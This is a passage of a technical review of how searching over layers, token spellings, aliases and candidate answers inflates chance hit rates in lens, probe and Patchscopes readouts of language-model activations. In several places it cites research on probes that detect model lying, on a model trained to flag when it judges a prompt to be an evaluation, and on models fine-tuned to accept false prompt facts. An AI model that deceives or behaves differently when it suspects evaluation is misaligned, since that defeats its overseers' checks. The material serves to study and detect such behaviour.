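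A nested score is useful as a check only if it is compared with a score that benefited from selection. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports no upward bias because ordinary cross-validation scored 0.005 higher than nested cross-validation on one model and 0.026 lower on another. However, the ordinary score used a fixed setting of eight dimensions rather than the best of those tried, so there was little upward bias to detect.

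Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, rotated over random seeds instead of folds. They gave a model nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the model's activations at one of them, and asked which sentence had been altered. They also trained a linear probe to find the answer from the activations. They chose the injection layer, the injection strength and the layer the probe read by mean accuracy on two seeds and scored those choices on the third, then repeated this for the other two seeds. Each seed supplied 40 new passages.

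In one comparison, on an untrained 32-billion-parameter network, Rubin and colleagues fixed the injection and chose only the probe's layer. All three rotations picked layer 60, where the probe was right 30.5 percent of the time. A control probe trained on shuffled labels was right 10.1 percent of the time, about what guessing gives. They read the control at the layer where the real probe had done best, rather than choosing a layer for it separately. Because the scores came from held-out data, this put the control at little disadvantage. If they had reported the real probe's best score on the same data used to choose its layer, the control would have needed its own layer search.

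The three held-out scores are not fully independent, because each seed is also used to choose the settings for the other two. Rubin and colleagues warn against treating the spread of these scores as the uncertainty from three separate experiments. Di Cicco's 50 splits are not fully independent either, because they all draw on the same 444 tasks.

### How held-out selection fails

One way is for the folds to share entities. In an early version of their study, Acharya and colleagues used only about 100 words and split the examples at random, so the same words appeared in training and test data. One model's probe for the most frequent letter in a word scored 1.000, peaking at layer 2. When they held out whole words, accuracy fell to 0.358, against 0.309 for always guessing the most common answer. With a pool of 6,000 words, it was 0.845. They note that the number of examples and the spacing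 of the layers also differed between these runs, but memorised words can evidently affect both the score and the choice of layer.

For a lens, the equivalent mistake is to put one question about Spain in the development set and another in the test set. A layer that ranks " Spain" high whatever the question would then do well on both. All questions with the same bridge entity should go in the same fold. The rotation over seeds doesn't fully meet this standard either. Rubin and colleagues drew their sentences from a pool of 100 and some of their vectors from 19 concepts, so the same sentences and concepts can recur in the held-out seed.

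Selection can also start again after the researcher has seen the test results. If someone runs a clean nested procedure, dislikes the outcome, changes the prompt and runs it again, they have used the test folds to choose a prompt, and readers can't detect this from any single run. Rubin and colleagues state that they fixed the setting for their main result only after examining the full sweep. Jeon and colleagues added their validation rule after seeing the first results and call their study exploratory for that reason.

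Finally, a layer that does best on the development data can still do poorly on other data. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose a layer for detecting deception by cross-validation on training data alone. Layer 12 of 32 had a perfect AUROC, but every layer from 11 to 20 reached at least 0.996, so there was little basis for choosing among them. At layer 12, four of their five probes stayed above 0.95 on one new data set. On another, where the model played characters with a reason to lie, the best probe reached only 0.706. They suggest that the first set resembled the training data more closely. It is unclear whether a different layer would have done better on the second.

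Overriding the layer chosen on validation data can make results worse. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the standard validation procedure picked unusually early layers of Llama 3.3 70B, 4 and 5, for two probes, and the main results use layers 22 and 36 instead. On one test, layer 22 scored 0.862 and layer 4 scored 0.645, but on another, layer 22 scored 0.170 and layer 4 scored 0.520. *Activation Oracles* (2025) also found that the choice of layer mattered more on tasks unlike those in training. Choosing a layer on held-out items guards against picking one that did well by chance, but that layer may still do poorly on a different kind of item.

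### A minimum within each test item

Held-out selection also doesn't correct for a search that continues within each test item. Suppose a researcher chooses a band of eight layers on development items, then counts a hit on a test item if the target reaches the top k at any layer in that band. The test items didn't influence the choice of band, but each one still gets eight tries. If the layers are independent, the foil with a 3 percent chance at each layer has an expected hit rate of 21.6 percent on both the development and test items. The match looks like a successful replication, but it only confirms the chance hit rate.

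Choosing the band with the highest raw hit rate on the development data can even make the search cover more layers. Widening a band never removes a hit, so no narrower band can have a higher rate than the widest one. Ni and Zou's measure is less vulnerable to this problem because it subtracts the hit rate of a control, which also benefits from a wider band.

Choosing on held-out data removes the per-item search only if the result is a single cell or an average over a band of layers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* takes such an average over layers fixed in advance. If the researcher still takes the best rank over several cells for each item, the foils need the same treatment. Even with a single layer, a small search remains when the score is the best of several token forms. Rubin and colleagues take the highest-scoring form of each sentence number when they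 read the model's answer, but they do this for all nine numbers.

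## How do spellings, aliases and candidate answers add chances?

Even when a readout uses a single layer, it can still involve a search over token forms. This search is easy to overlook because a list of accepted spellings looks like a definition of the target. It is also hard to avoid, because a single exact token misses much of what a model represents.

### Why one token is not enough

Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, give common words their own token and split most names and phrases into pieces. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* tests lenses on 2,400 fill-in-the-blank questions whose unstated middle step is a concept that takes two to four tokens. Most of these concepts are phrases, like "black hole", but 37 percent are single words that tokenizers split, like "blackmail". Because a lens scores only single tokens, its list has no entry for "black hole". For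 a question describing the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the J-lens for Llama-3.1-8B can only rank pieces such as "black", which comes eighth at layer 24.

A concept can also appear in another language. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model, to accept false statements given in its prompt. To test whether the model still represented the statements as false, they looked for words such as "wrong" and "mistaken" in the top ten of its J-lens lists. Those lists mix English and Chinese, so they used 15 English words and 35 Chinese ones.

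Even "yes" has different tokens for its different written forms. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about images. For some analyses, they gave a probe the scores of every form of "yes" and "no", such as "Yes" and "NO", instead of keeping only the best score.

Suppose the target is New Zealand. A generous list might accept everything in this table:

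| Kind of variant | Examples | What else could cause a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Space and case forms | " Zealand", "Zealand" | Very little |
| Aliases | "NZ", "Aotearoa" | Very little, if the tokenizer keeps them whole |
| Related words | "Kiwi" | The fruit or the bird |
| Translations | "Nouvelle-Zélande" | New Caledonia, if the first token is only "Nouvelle" |
| First tokens | " New" | New York, New Delhi or the ordinary word "new" |

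A foil such as Norway may have fewer accepted forms.

### Six variants against two

Suppose every variant has a 0.1 percent chance of a false hit at each layer, the researcher searches 32 layers, and all the opportunities are independent. The target has six variants and the foil has two:

target: 1 − 0.999^(6 × 32) = 17.5 percent

foil: 1 − 0.999^(2 × 32) = 6.2 percent

The target leads by 11 percentage points even though the model represents neither word. On 200 items, that is about 35 hits against 12, which would give a p-value below 0.001 in an ordinary significance test. The two rates do differ, but the word list causes the difference.

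Real variants overlap, which narrows the gap between target and foil. If the 32 layers count as eight independent looks, the target's six variants as three, and the foil's two as one and a half, the false-hit rates fall to 2.4 percent for the target and 1.2 percent for the foil. The gap is then about one percentage point, but the target still gets twice as many false hits. The amount of overlap probably depends on the kind of variant. The ranks of " Spain" and "Spain" should rise and fall together more than those of a name and its translation into another script.

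The variants on a list can also have different chance rates. Suppose five of the target's six variants are rare words with the 0.1 percent rate, and the sixth is a common fragment that makes the top k by chance 2 percent of the time at each layer. If the layers are independent, the five rare variants alone would give a false hit on 14.8 percent of items, and adding the fragment raises this to 55 percent. The number of variants is therefore a poor guide to the false-hit rate when a list contains a common token like " New".

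First tokens cause a further problem because many entities share them. If the model represents New York, a researcher looking for New Zealand will find " New" near the top. This is a false hit for New Zealand, though not a chance hit in the usual sense, because the model does represent something that starts with "New". A comparison with Norway as the foil wrongly favors New Zealand, and a comparison with New Caledonia can't separate the two because they share the first token. A rule that accepts any token of the concept, as in the grid count by Yan and colleagues, has the same problem with later tokens such as "hole".

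Comparisons between models can also be unequal, because the same strings can split into different numbers of tokens. In the benchmark from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, 81 percent of the concepts take two tokens in Gemma-3-12B, compared with 72 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. A researcher who keeps only single-token aliases will therefore have longer lists for some models than for others.

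### Several acceptable answers

Some questions have more than one right answer. "A country that borders Spain" could be France, Portugal, Andorra or Morocco. With two variants each, these four answers make eight variants, which in the example above gives a 22.6 percent chance of a false hit, compared with 6.2 percent for a question with only one right answer. If one condition contains more questions with several right answers than another, it will score higher.

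In another common design, the researcher takes a closed list of candidates and checks which one the readout ranks highest. This removes much of the problem with topical words, because the candidates are all the same kind of word. However, one candidate always comes first, so with five equally likely candidates, the right one leads at any given layer 20 percent of the time. If the researcher counts a success whenever it leads in at least one of eight independent layers, the chance rate is 83 percent.

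Sometimes a group of words stands for one concept, such as falsehood or being under evaluation. Suppose a group has 50 words with three token forms each, in a vocabulary of 150,000. If ranks were uniform and independent, at least one of the 150 tokens would appear in a given top-ten list about 1 percent of the time, and in at least one of 32 such lists about 27 percent of the time. If the researcher also reads every token of a long answer, a hit is almost certain.

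Sutradhar and Roger avoid this by counting instead of keeping the best. At each layer and each token of the answer, they count how many of the top ten entries are on their list, then average the counts over the answer and over facts. One lucky list among thousands hardly changes the average. The expected count under uniform ranks is also easy to work out:

expected count = k × (number of tokens on the word list) / V

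For the invented group of 150 tokens, this gives an expected count of 0.01 per top-ten list. Correlation between layers doesn't change the expected count, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Doubling the word list still doubles the expected count, but Sutradhar and Roger apply the same list to true and false statements, so neither gets more chances than the other.

Sutradhar and Roger put the statements inside a tag that marks them as facts. Just after the original model had read a false statement, its lists contained an average of 0.534 falsity words over layers 16 to 28, compared with 0.007 after a true one. After fine-tuning, the figures were 0.013 and 0.010. The model may still have registered the falsehood but used different words for it. The Chinese words on the list of falsity words came from the model's own reasoning, and fine-tuning could have changed that vocabulary.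 Sutradhar and Roger got much the same results when they refitted the lens to the fine-tuned models, but this tests the lens, not the choice of words. When they gave the fine-tuned models false statements without the tag, the average count was 0.31 to 0.34, compared with 1.74 for the original model. This is better evidence for the list, because it shows that the list could still pick up something after fine-tuning.

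### Famous entities have more names

Unequal numbers of variants bias the results most when the number is related to what the study is investigating. The United States is also called the US, the USA, America and the States, while Liechtenstein usually goes by one name. If a researcher takes aliases from an encyclopedia or a database, well-known entities will probably get longer lists, since more people have written about them and given them nicknames and abbreviations.

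Suppose the study asks whether models are more likely to work out the middle step of a question when that step is a famous entity. If famous entities have six variants and obscure ones have two, the example above produces hit rates of 17.5 and 6.2 percent even if the model never represents the middle step. The hit rate would rise with fame, as the hypothesis predicts. This pattern might also appear in every model, because every model gets the same aliases.

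This effect is hypothetical, and tokenization could push the other way. Obscure names are less likely than famous ones to have a token of their own and more likely to start with a short fragment that also begins many other words, so they get more false hits if the researcher accepts first tokens. The model may also have actually learned more about famous entities. To separate these explanations, a researcher can give each target a foil that is about as famous and has as many variants, then check whether the foils' hit rate also rises with fame. Scoring every entity on only one variant is a simpler check, but it doesn't remove the differences in how common the tokens are.

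### Naming the target after looking

So far, the researcher has written down a list before looking at the lens output. In exploratory work, people often look first and then decide which word matters. Someone who scans the top ten tokens at each of 32 layers sees up to 320 different tokens, or fewer if neighboring layers repeat each other.

Suppose a model refuses a request and a reader scans the lists to find out why. They may conclude that the model suspected an evaluation if "test" or "fake" appears, that it was worried about the law if "police" appears, or that it was worried about a victim if "child" appears. The reader has no fixed target, so the search set includes every word they would have found meaningful.

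As a rough calculation, suppose ranks are uniform over a vocabulary of 150,000. One word named in advance then has a 0.2 percent chance of being among 320 distinct tokens. If the reader would have accepted any of 500 words, the chance of finding at least one is about 66 percent, or 39 percent with only 150 distinct tokens. The 66 and 39 percent figures are probably too low, because the words that fit a story best are topical, and topical words rank better than the uniform assumption implies.

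The same token at the same rank is therefore much stronger evidence if the researcher named it beforehand. Nobody can work out the exact chance rate for a word chosen afterwards, because that would require a list of all the other words the reader would have accepted.

Comparing the word across two prompts helps only partly. In one illustration from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, the concept "humour or irony" ranks 3rd when a phrase appears in a sarcastic context and 4,930th when the same phrase appears in a sincere one. A concept picked because it ranks high in one context will usually rank lower in the other, even if the contexts don't differ in any relevant way. That is less of a concern here because irony is the obvious concept to name in advance for such a pair. To test the result, a researcher would take the concept from the first pair, fix its accepted forms, and check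 its rank in new pairs.

### Fixing the word list

The simplest remedy is to fix the list of accepted variants before scoring anything. This prevents anyone from adding variants later for the items that missed, but the list can still give some answers more variants than others. It is better to write a rule, such as "the name with and without a leading space, plus its Chinese translation", and apply it to targets and foils alike.

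The next step is to remove tokens that can't distinguish the target from its rivals. Ni and Zou, for example, remove tokens shared by two roles of the same item. This helps with collisions within an item, but if New York isn't one of the item's roles, the token "New" can still count as a hit for New Zealand when it comes from New York. Removing all common first tokens would fix that but leave some entities with no tokens to look up, and dropping those entities changes the set of items being studied.

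Equalizing the lists removes the advantage of having more names, provided the variants have similar chance rates. If the target has six variants and the foil has two, the researcher can score the target on each of its fifteen possible pairs of variants and average the results. In the example without any signal, the target then scores 6.2 percent, the same as the foil. But averaging can hide real hits. If the model represents the target strongly but only one of the six variants shows it, that variant appears in five of the fifteen pairs, so the hit gets only a third of its full weight. Choosing foils that also have six variants avoids this loss, where such foils exist. Using only the target's two best-scoring variants would reintroduce the search bias.

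Another approach is to add up the probabilities of all the variants instead of taking the best rank:

P(concept) = p(variant 1) + p(variant 2) + … + p(variant n)

Summing the probabilities of all variants still favors concepts with longer lists. If every variant has the same small background probability, a concept with six variants has three times the background total of a concept with two. The researcher could divide by the number of variants, but that would penalize concepts with one dominant form. A target with a probability of 0.06 on one variant and almost nothing on five others would average 0.01, while a target with 0.06 on one variant and almost nothing on one other would average 0.03. The sum is also never smaller than its largest term, so one variant with a high probability by chance can still produce a high score. If the researcher keeps only the layer with the highest sum, that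 reintroduces the search over layers.

The bias from list length matters much less when a researcher compares the same word group across prompts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* does this with groups of words about evaluation and deployment, and a control group of everyday objects such as "lamp" and "mango". The study trained a model to put a special symbol in its answer when it judged a prompt to be an evaluation, then used the total probability the J-lens gives to each group to predict whether the symbol would appear. Each group contains the same words for every prompt, so a long list doesn't favor either outcome.

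Word choice still made a large difference. Just before the model began its reasoning, a readout based on Anthropic's approach had a median AUROC of 0.531 over four benchmarks, barely above chance. A readout that used the difference between an extended evaluation list and an extended deployment list reached 0.717. That was the best of 22 readouts at the best of 11 positions, and the study identified both after scoring, so 0.717 is probably somewhat too high. Choosing one list in advance would have removed part of this search, but that list might have been the one that scored 0.531.

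### Scoring the whole concept

All these remedies still treat a phrase as a collection of tokens. Averaging the directions of "black" and "hole" doesn't solve the problem, because "hole black" would get the same average. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* proposes a method called Concept Lens that gives each phrase its own score. At each layer, it works as follows:

1. Take the top 100 tokens of an ordinary lens list and select up to 60 of them as possible first tokens: at most 20 each from ranks 1 to 20, 21 to 50 and 51 to 100.
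2. Show the model the original question and one of these tokens, and let it complete the token into a phrase of up to four tokens.
3. Merge the results and keep at most 25 candidate phrases.
4. Put each candidate into a fixed text that asks the model to remember it and then states that Paris is the capital of France. Combine the activations from that last sentence into a direction for the candidate.
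5. Rank the candidates together with every token in the vocabulary by how well their directions agree with the original activation.

The search budget is therefore the same for every question, no matter how many names the target has. The final score is still the best rank over a band of 26 to 52 layers, depending on the model. The study fixed each band before looking at the results.

If the target isn't among the candidates at a layer, it gets an infinite rank there, and if it isn't among them at any layer, the question counts as a miss. With the J-lens on Llama-3.1-8B, the target was among the candidates on 49.2 percent of questions and reached the top ten on 44.3 percent. Leaving out the questions where the target was never a candidate would have raised the top-ten rate from 44 to 90 percent.

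Averaged over five models, Concept Lens put the target in the top ten on 36.6 percent of questions with the J-lens and 54.5 percent with the R-lens, a modified J-lens intended to work better in early layers. Template Lens, which looks phrases up in a fixed bank of 38,400 concepts, reached 21.7 percent. Its bank contained only 25.7 percent of the targets, so it could not have scored much higher.

The random baseline for these results is at most 0.08 percent, but it is too easy to beat because it shuffles the ranking at each layer. This accounts for the number of layers but assumes that every entry is equally likely to rank high. A stricter comparison uses pairs of questions that ask for the same property of different concepts, limited to pairs where both targets were already among the candidates. The target reached the top ten at one fixed layer in 61 to 87 percent of cases, depending on the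 model, when the activation came from its own question, and in 0.7 to 10.1 percent when it came from the partner question. This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the activation, but a plausible wrong concept can still reach the top ten far more often than it would in a shuffled ranking, even without a search over layers.

The candidate list is weaker evidence, because the model sees the question while it writes the phrases. Given the question and the correct first token, it completed the target 89.9 percent of the time. Without any token from the lens, it still proposed the target on 43 to 71 percent of questions, and for Qwen3.6-27B, using no tokens worked better than using tokens from the R-lens. Finding "black hole" among the candidates may therefore only show that the model can solve the riddle when asked, so the evidence about the activation comes from the ranking.

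Concept Lens also partly solves the problem of shared first tokens. The study found 37 pairs of questions whose targets begin with the same token, and counted a success only if each question's activation favored its own target. A first-token score ties on every pair. Concept Lens succeeded on 19 to 26 pairs, depending on the model, while guessing would succeed on about nine.

Even with whole phrases, the rule for what counts as a match can change which method scores higher. The study compared Concept Lens with Oracle Lens, which uses a trained model to describe an activation in free text. Both read one layer of Qwen3.6-27B and gave up to ten outputs per question. When the output had to match the target exactly, Concept Lens with the J-lens scored 1.08 percent and Oracle Lens scored 0.38 percent. When the target only had to appear somewhere in the output, Concept Lens stayed at 1.08 percent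 and Oracle Lens rose to 2.17 percent.

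## How much search have published studies allowed?

Studies differ widely in how many places they look for a match, which can matter as much as the rule for what counts as one. Some read one position at each layer, while another generates thousands of short texts for every question.

### Any layer, one position

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts: word association, two-step questions, multilingual prompts, order of operations, poetry and typos. For each prompt, they fixed the position to read and the single-token words to look for. A word counted as recovered if it reached the top k at any layer. Pass@k is the share of words recovered, and the final score averages it over k on a logarithmic scale, so the range from k = 1 to 10 counts as much as the range from 10 to 100.

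A word whose best rank is r adds nothing to pass@k while k is below r, and counts fully from there on. If k runs up to K, each word therefore scores

score = 1 − log r / log K

or zero if r is worse than K. With K = 1,000, best ranks of 1, 10 and 100 score 1, 0.67 and 0.33. The measure is the best rank over layers on another scale, so a longer search inflates it too.

With uniform ranks and M independent layers, an unrelated word would score roughly

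chance score ≈ M(K − 1) / (V ln K)

For 23 layers and a vocabulary of 150,000, this is about 0.02 if K is 1,000 and 0.003 if K is 100. Overlap between layers lowers the figure, but a topical word can score much higher. A foil whose best rank is usually around 100 would score 0.33 if K is 1,000.

An online tutorial, *The Jacobian lens*, ran the same six prompt sets on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, taking the best rank over 23 layers:

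| Prompt set | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Two-step questions | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Association | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

Uniform chance can't explain the J-lens scores in the first four rows, though words that merely fit the topic may contribute to them. The tutorial counts poetry as a sixth win for the J-lens, but it reports no chance baseline. Without a foil's score, we can't tell whether either lens read anything there.

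A best rank can't show that a word becomes readable earlier and at more layers, though the tutorial also interprets a higher score this way. A word that reaches rank 5 at one late layer scores the same as a word that stays at rank 5 for half the network. Comparing the lenses layer by layer shows a more modest advantage for the J-lens. Its advantage was largest at layer 17, where it ranked 59.5 percent of the expected words better than the logit lens did. In the early layers, it did so for 15.8 percent.

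Gurnee and colleagues encountered the same limitation. When they restricted the J-lens to a single output position, leaving out effects on later tokens, it scored only slightly above the logit lens, although it looked better to them in earlier layers. An any-layer score counts a word as found by both lenses if the word is still readable near the end of the network, where the logit lens works well.

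Tracking only one written form of an answer removes one search but can understate a result. For a French prompt about the season after summer, the tutorial's text puts "summer" near rank 2 under the J-lens. The form the tutorial tracks, which has a leading space, never ranks better than 12, so the rank near 2 presumably came from another form.

### Does every lens get the same search?

Gurnee and colleagues compare three lenses over the same number of layers, but the chance of a false hit depends on how many distinct tokens each lens lists across those layers. The tuned lens may list fewer because it tends to skip ahead to the answer, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* also notes. If it lists "Madrid" and much the same neighbours at twenty layers, a foil such as "Norway" is little more likely to appear in any of the twenty lists than in a single one.

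Suppose, with invented numbers, that the J-lens recovers the bridge entity on 60 percent of questions and the tuned lens on 40 percent, while foils turn up on 12 percent of questions with the J-lens and 4 percent with the tuned lens. Subtracting the foil rates leaves 48 points for the J-lens and 36 for the tuned lens, so the J-lens's advantage shrinks from 20 points to 12. This possibility is a reason to run foils through each lens separately, but it doesn't show that the published ranking is wrong.

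Noisy layers probably add the most distinct tokens. The tutorial hides layers 1 to 5 in its display for this reason, but includes them in its scores. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* avoids them by starting at layer 24.

### Changing the activation

Gurnee and colleagues have evidence that doesn't depend on these scores. They also changed activations along the directions that the J-lens assigns to words and watched what the model did. In an ablation, they removed a word's direction. If d is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

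h − (h · d) d

A coordinate swap exchanges an activation's components along two words' directions. For a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne, swapping France and Italy should change the answer from Paris to Rome. Such swaps did change the answers to multi-step questions. In the middle layers, swapping the intermediate step (here, the country) worked better than swapping the answer, which would be surprising if the direction for France worked only because it resembled the one for Paris.

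Search bias doesn't easily explain the swap results. If a word reached the top ten at one of sixty layers only by luck, there is no reason to expect it to redirect the answer to the matching capital. But we can't tell from the swaps what share of the hits in the six prompt sets came from chance.

Researchers can also search over the settings of an intervention. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) repeated the experiments on an ordinary model, Qwen3.6-27B, and on two models that run the same layers several times. One of their ablations had no effect when they removed a single direction but had an effect when they removed ten.

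Wang and Reid accept a readout as valid only if the word's rank improves on a chance baseline of about V/2 and its direction supports an intervention. V/2 is the right median for one word at one layer, both chosen in advance. The median would be about V/5 for the best of three independent candidate words, and about V/25 for one word's best rank over 17 independent layers.

The difference hardly matters in their clearest example. Huginn, one of the looped models, receives its encoded input again on each of sixteen passes through its core layers. When Wang and Reid cut off that input from the eighth pass onwards, the median rank of the unspoken answer worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one pass and then to about 40,000. They used the same readout before and after the cut, so the size of the search can't explain the change.

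### Three thousand texts for one question

Earlier work on two-step questions searched much more widely. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used a method called Patchscopes, which gets the model to describe one of its own activations. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the procedure was:

1. Record the activation at "Imagine", the last token of the first step, at one source layer.
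2. Give the model a second prompt containing short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder "x".
3. Replace the activation of "x" at one target layer with the recorded one.
4. Sample three continuations.
5. Repeat for every pair of source and target layers.

A source layer counted as encoding the bridge entity if any of its continuations named John Lennon. A 32-layer model produces 32 × 3 = 96 continuations per source layer, or 3,072 per question. The 80-layer Llama 3 70B produces 19,200 per question.

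The same arithmetic applies even though there is no ranked list. Suppose an unrelated activation produces the bridge entity's name in one out of 10,000 continuations. If the continuations were independent, a 32-layer model would produce at least one false hit on 26 percent of questions and an 80-layer model on 85 percent. The real figures are probably lower, since continuations from neighbouring layers overlap.

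Using Patchscopes, Biran and colleagues found the bridge entity in 41 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. They had removed questions that a model could answer without the source entity or without the first relation. This filter guards against shortcuts to the final answer but doesn't measure how often Patchscopes outputs a popular entity by chance.

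Differences in search size make comparisons between small and large models doubtful. On questions the models answered correctly, the rate was 63 percent for Llama 3 70B and 46 percent for Llama 3 8B, but the larger model got more than six times as many continuations. Search size isn't the only influence on the rate, because the highest rates came from Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers. Comparisons within a model are safer because correct and incorrect cases get the same search. Llama 2 7B had a rate of 56 percent on correct cases and 41 percent on incorrect ones, while Llama 3 8B had 46 percent on both.

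Biran and colleagues also report the first layer at which each entity appeared. This is another minimum over layers, and chance pulls it towards the early ones. If each of n layers has the same independent probability q of a false hit, the average first hit, among questions with any hit, comes at layer

1/q − n(1 − q)^n / (1 − (1 − q)^n)

On the questions Llama 2 7B answered correctly, the bridge entity appeared at the end of the first step in 56 percent of cases, at layer 8.9 on average. The final answer appeared at the last token in 73 percent of cases, at layer 16.2 on average. Chance hits spread evenly over the 32 layers would give averages of about layer 14 for the bridge and layer 13 for the answer. Evenly spread chance hits therefore can't explain why the bridge appeared seven layers earlier than the answer, though chance hits concentrated in the early layers could explain some of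 the gap.

The best-known figure in the study also comes from a search. In back-patching, Biran and colleagues copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue. At least one such copy produced the right answer for up to 66 percent of the questions a model had got wrong. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so a question that can use its own best pair gets up to 496 new attempts. Biran and colleagues fairly describe the result as potential for improvement, since a system that didn't know the answer would have to choose the pair some other way.

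### Filtering out lucky matches

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, directly addressed the problem of lucky matches at early layers. They used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps and noticed that activations from shallow layers can produce random text, which often mentions countries and cities that may match the bridge entity by chance.

They tried three filters. Global filtering compares each generated text with the original question and removes the least similar texts across the whole data set. Local filtering does the same within each question. Layer filtering discards everything from source layers below a threshold. Most settings barely changed the results, so they focused on global and local filters that removed 90 percent of the texts.

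Their main claim is that the final answer can become readable before the first bridge entity, which would contradict the idea that models solve such questions one step at a time. The clearest case is Llama 3 8B on four-step questions:

| Texts used | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token | Answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.61 | 4.24 | 1.37 layers |
| Best 10%, global filter | 5.93 | 5.76 | 0.17 layers |
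| Best 10%, local filter | 5.88 | 5.10 | 0.78 layers |

The order stays the same under both filters, but the global filter removes most of the gap. On GPT-J-6B, the other model tested, the final answer to four-step questions came several layers after the first bridge entity, with or without a filter.

Liu and colleagues also counted individual questions on Llama 3 8B. Among four-step questions where both entities appeared, the answer came strictly first in 69.8 percent, compared with 46.0 percent for three steps and 37.2 percent for two. A reversed order on a single question means little, because it is common in two-step questions even though they see no inversion in the two-step averages. The rise from 37 to 70 percent is stronger evidence, but an entity with a higher rate of lucky matches also tends to have an earlier first match. If four-step questions end more often in a common country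 or language, lucky matches could explain some of the rise.

Similarity to the question is also an imperfect test for luck. It should remove a stray mention of Samsung when the question is about geography, but a mention of the wrong country would stay in because it may resemble the question as much as a mention of the right one.

### Counting cells instead of keeping the best

Yan and colleagues count the total number of top-ten cells, which they call an intermediate-concept recall rate. This total grows with the size of the layer-by-position grid. The measure uses 35 of the 36 layers in their model, Qwen3-8B, so a 20-token prompt has 700 cells and a 40-token prompt has 1,400.

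If ranks were uniform, a random token would reach the top ten in an average of about 0.05 cells out of 700. A topical foil with a 1 percent chance in each cell would average 7 cells, or 14 with the longer prompt. The ordinary J-lens averaged 4.7 cells on association prompts, 16.6 on two-step questions and 40.1 on multilingual prompts. The differences between these prompt types may reflect prompt length and the number of words counted as the concept, so they don't show which kind of concept the lens reads best.

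Yan and colleagues mainly use the measure to compare lenses on the same prompts, so the search is equally large for each lens. They refitted the J-lens using only the pairs of positions where a nudge at one has the strongest effect on the final state at the other. Keeping the top 20 percent of pairs raised the average over the six prompt sets from 18.7 to 22.1 cells. Keeping the top 10 percent gave 22.0, half gave 18.6, and 1 percent gave 16.5. On two-step questions, the 20 percent version scored slightly below the original. A filtered lens may also rank topical words higher in general, which only a count for foils would reveal.

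The grid positions before the clue provide a partial check. In a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the model has not yet read the clue at positions before "boot". If "Italy" reaches the top ten at those positions, it does so because of the topic or by chance.

A second measure from Yan and colleagues is much less affected by luck. It counts how many consecutive layers, ending at the last one, have the actual next token as the lens's top token. A lucky hit in the middle of the network doesn't add to that count. The measure suits the next token, which should stay on top once the model has computed it, but it could miss an intermediate step, which may appear and then fade.

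Wang and Reid also count cells, but by a different rule. They approximate each activation as a sum of a few word directions and count a cell as occupied when a word has a large enough share. They wanted to know whether a middle band of layers in Ouro, a model that runs its 48 layers four times, holds more of these words than the other layers. In the fourth run, the band averaged 22.3 occupied cells per layer and the other layers averaged 16.6. But the band has 17 layers and the rest have 30, so the other layers have more occupied cells in total, about 498 compared with 379. Wang and Reid report rates per layer for this reason.

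### A failed replication on GPT-2

Reporting results layer by layer avoids the search over layers, but common words can still distort the ranks, as they did in a self-described beginner's independent attempt to replicate the J-lens on GPT-2. The test recorded the rank each lens gave to the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens had a worse median rank than the logit lens at all 11 layers. On GPT-2 medium, it had a worse median rank at 22 of 23 layers and nearly the same one at the other, where the two medians were 221 and 220.

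The replicator then checked whether word frequency explained the ranks. Both lenses add the same token-specific constant to each token's score, whatever the activation contains, and across tokens this constant had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Removing it worsened the median rank at the earliest layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens, in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The logit lens still did better than the J-lens at every layer, so frequency had improved both lenses' ranks but didn't explain the logit lens's advantage.

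One variation of the J-lens, which set all but the largest 1 percent of the numbers in its matrices to zero, did beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. Reported alone, this result would have looked like a success. However, the lens's top five tokens were filler such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts. The remaining nonzero numbers mostly traced to two dimensions in which GPT-2's activations are known to be unusually large. A lens that gives nearly the same list for every prompt can do well when the correct next token is often a common one.

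The result is weak evidence about the J-lens on larger models. It comes from GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves the J-lens little to correct. The main test also used the next token, while Gurnee and colleagues designed the J-lens to find words the model may produce later. The replicator also tested the next few tokens at one layer, and the J-lens did worse there too.

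The first fit used 30 text sequences, compared with a thousand in the original work. The small corpus is probably not the main problem, because refitting on 150 sequences changed almost nothing, and Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts worked nearly as well as a thousand on their models. Excluding the first 32 positions of each sequence from the fit made more difference. It improved the J-lens's average median rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the J-lens still lost at every layer.

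### Are readouts only meant to suggest hypotheses?

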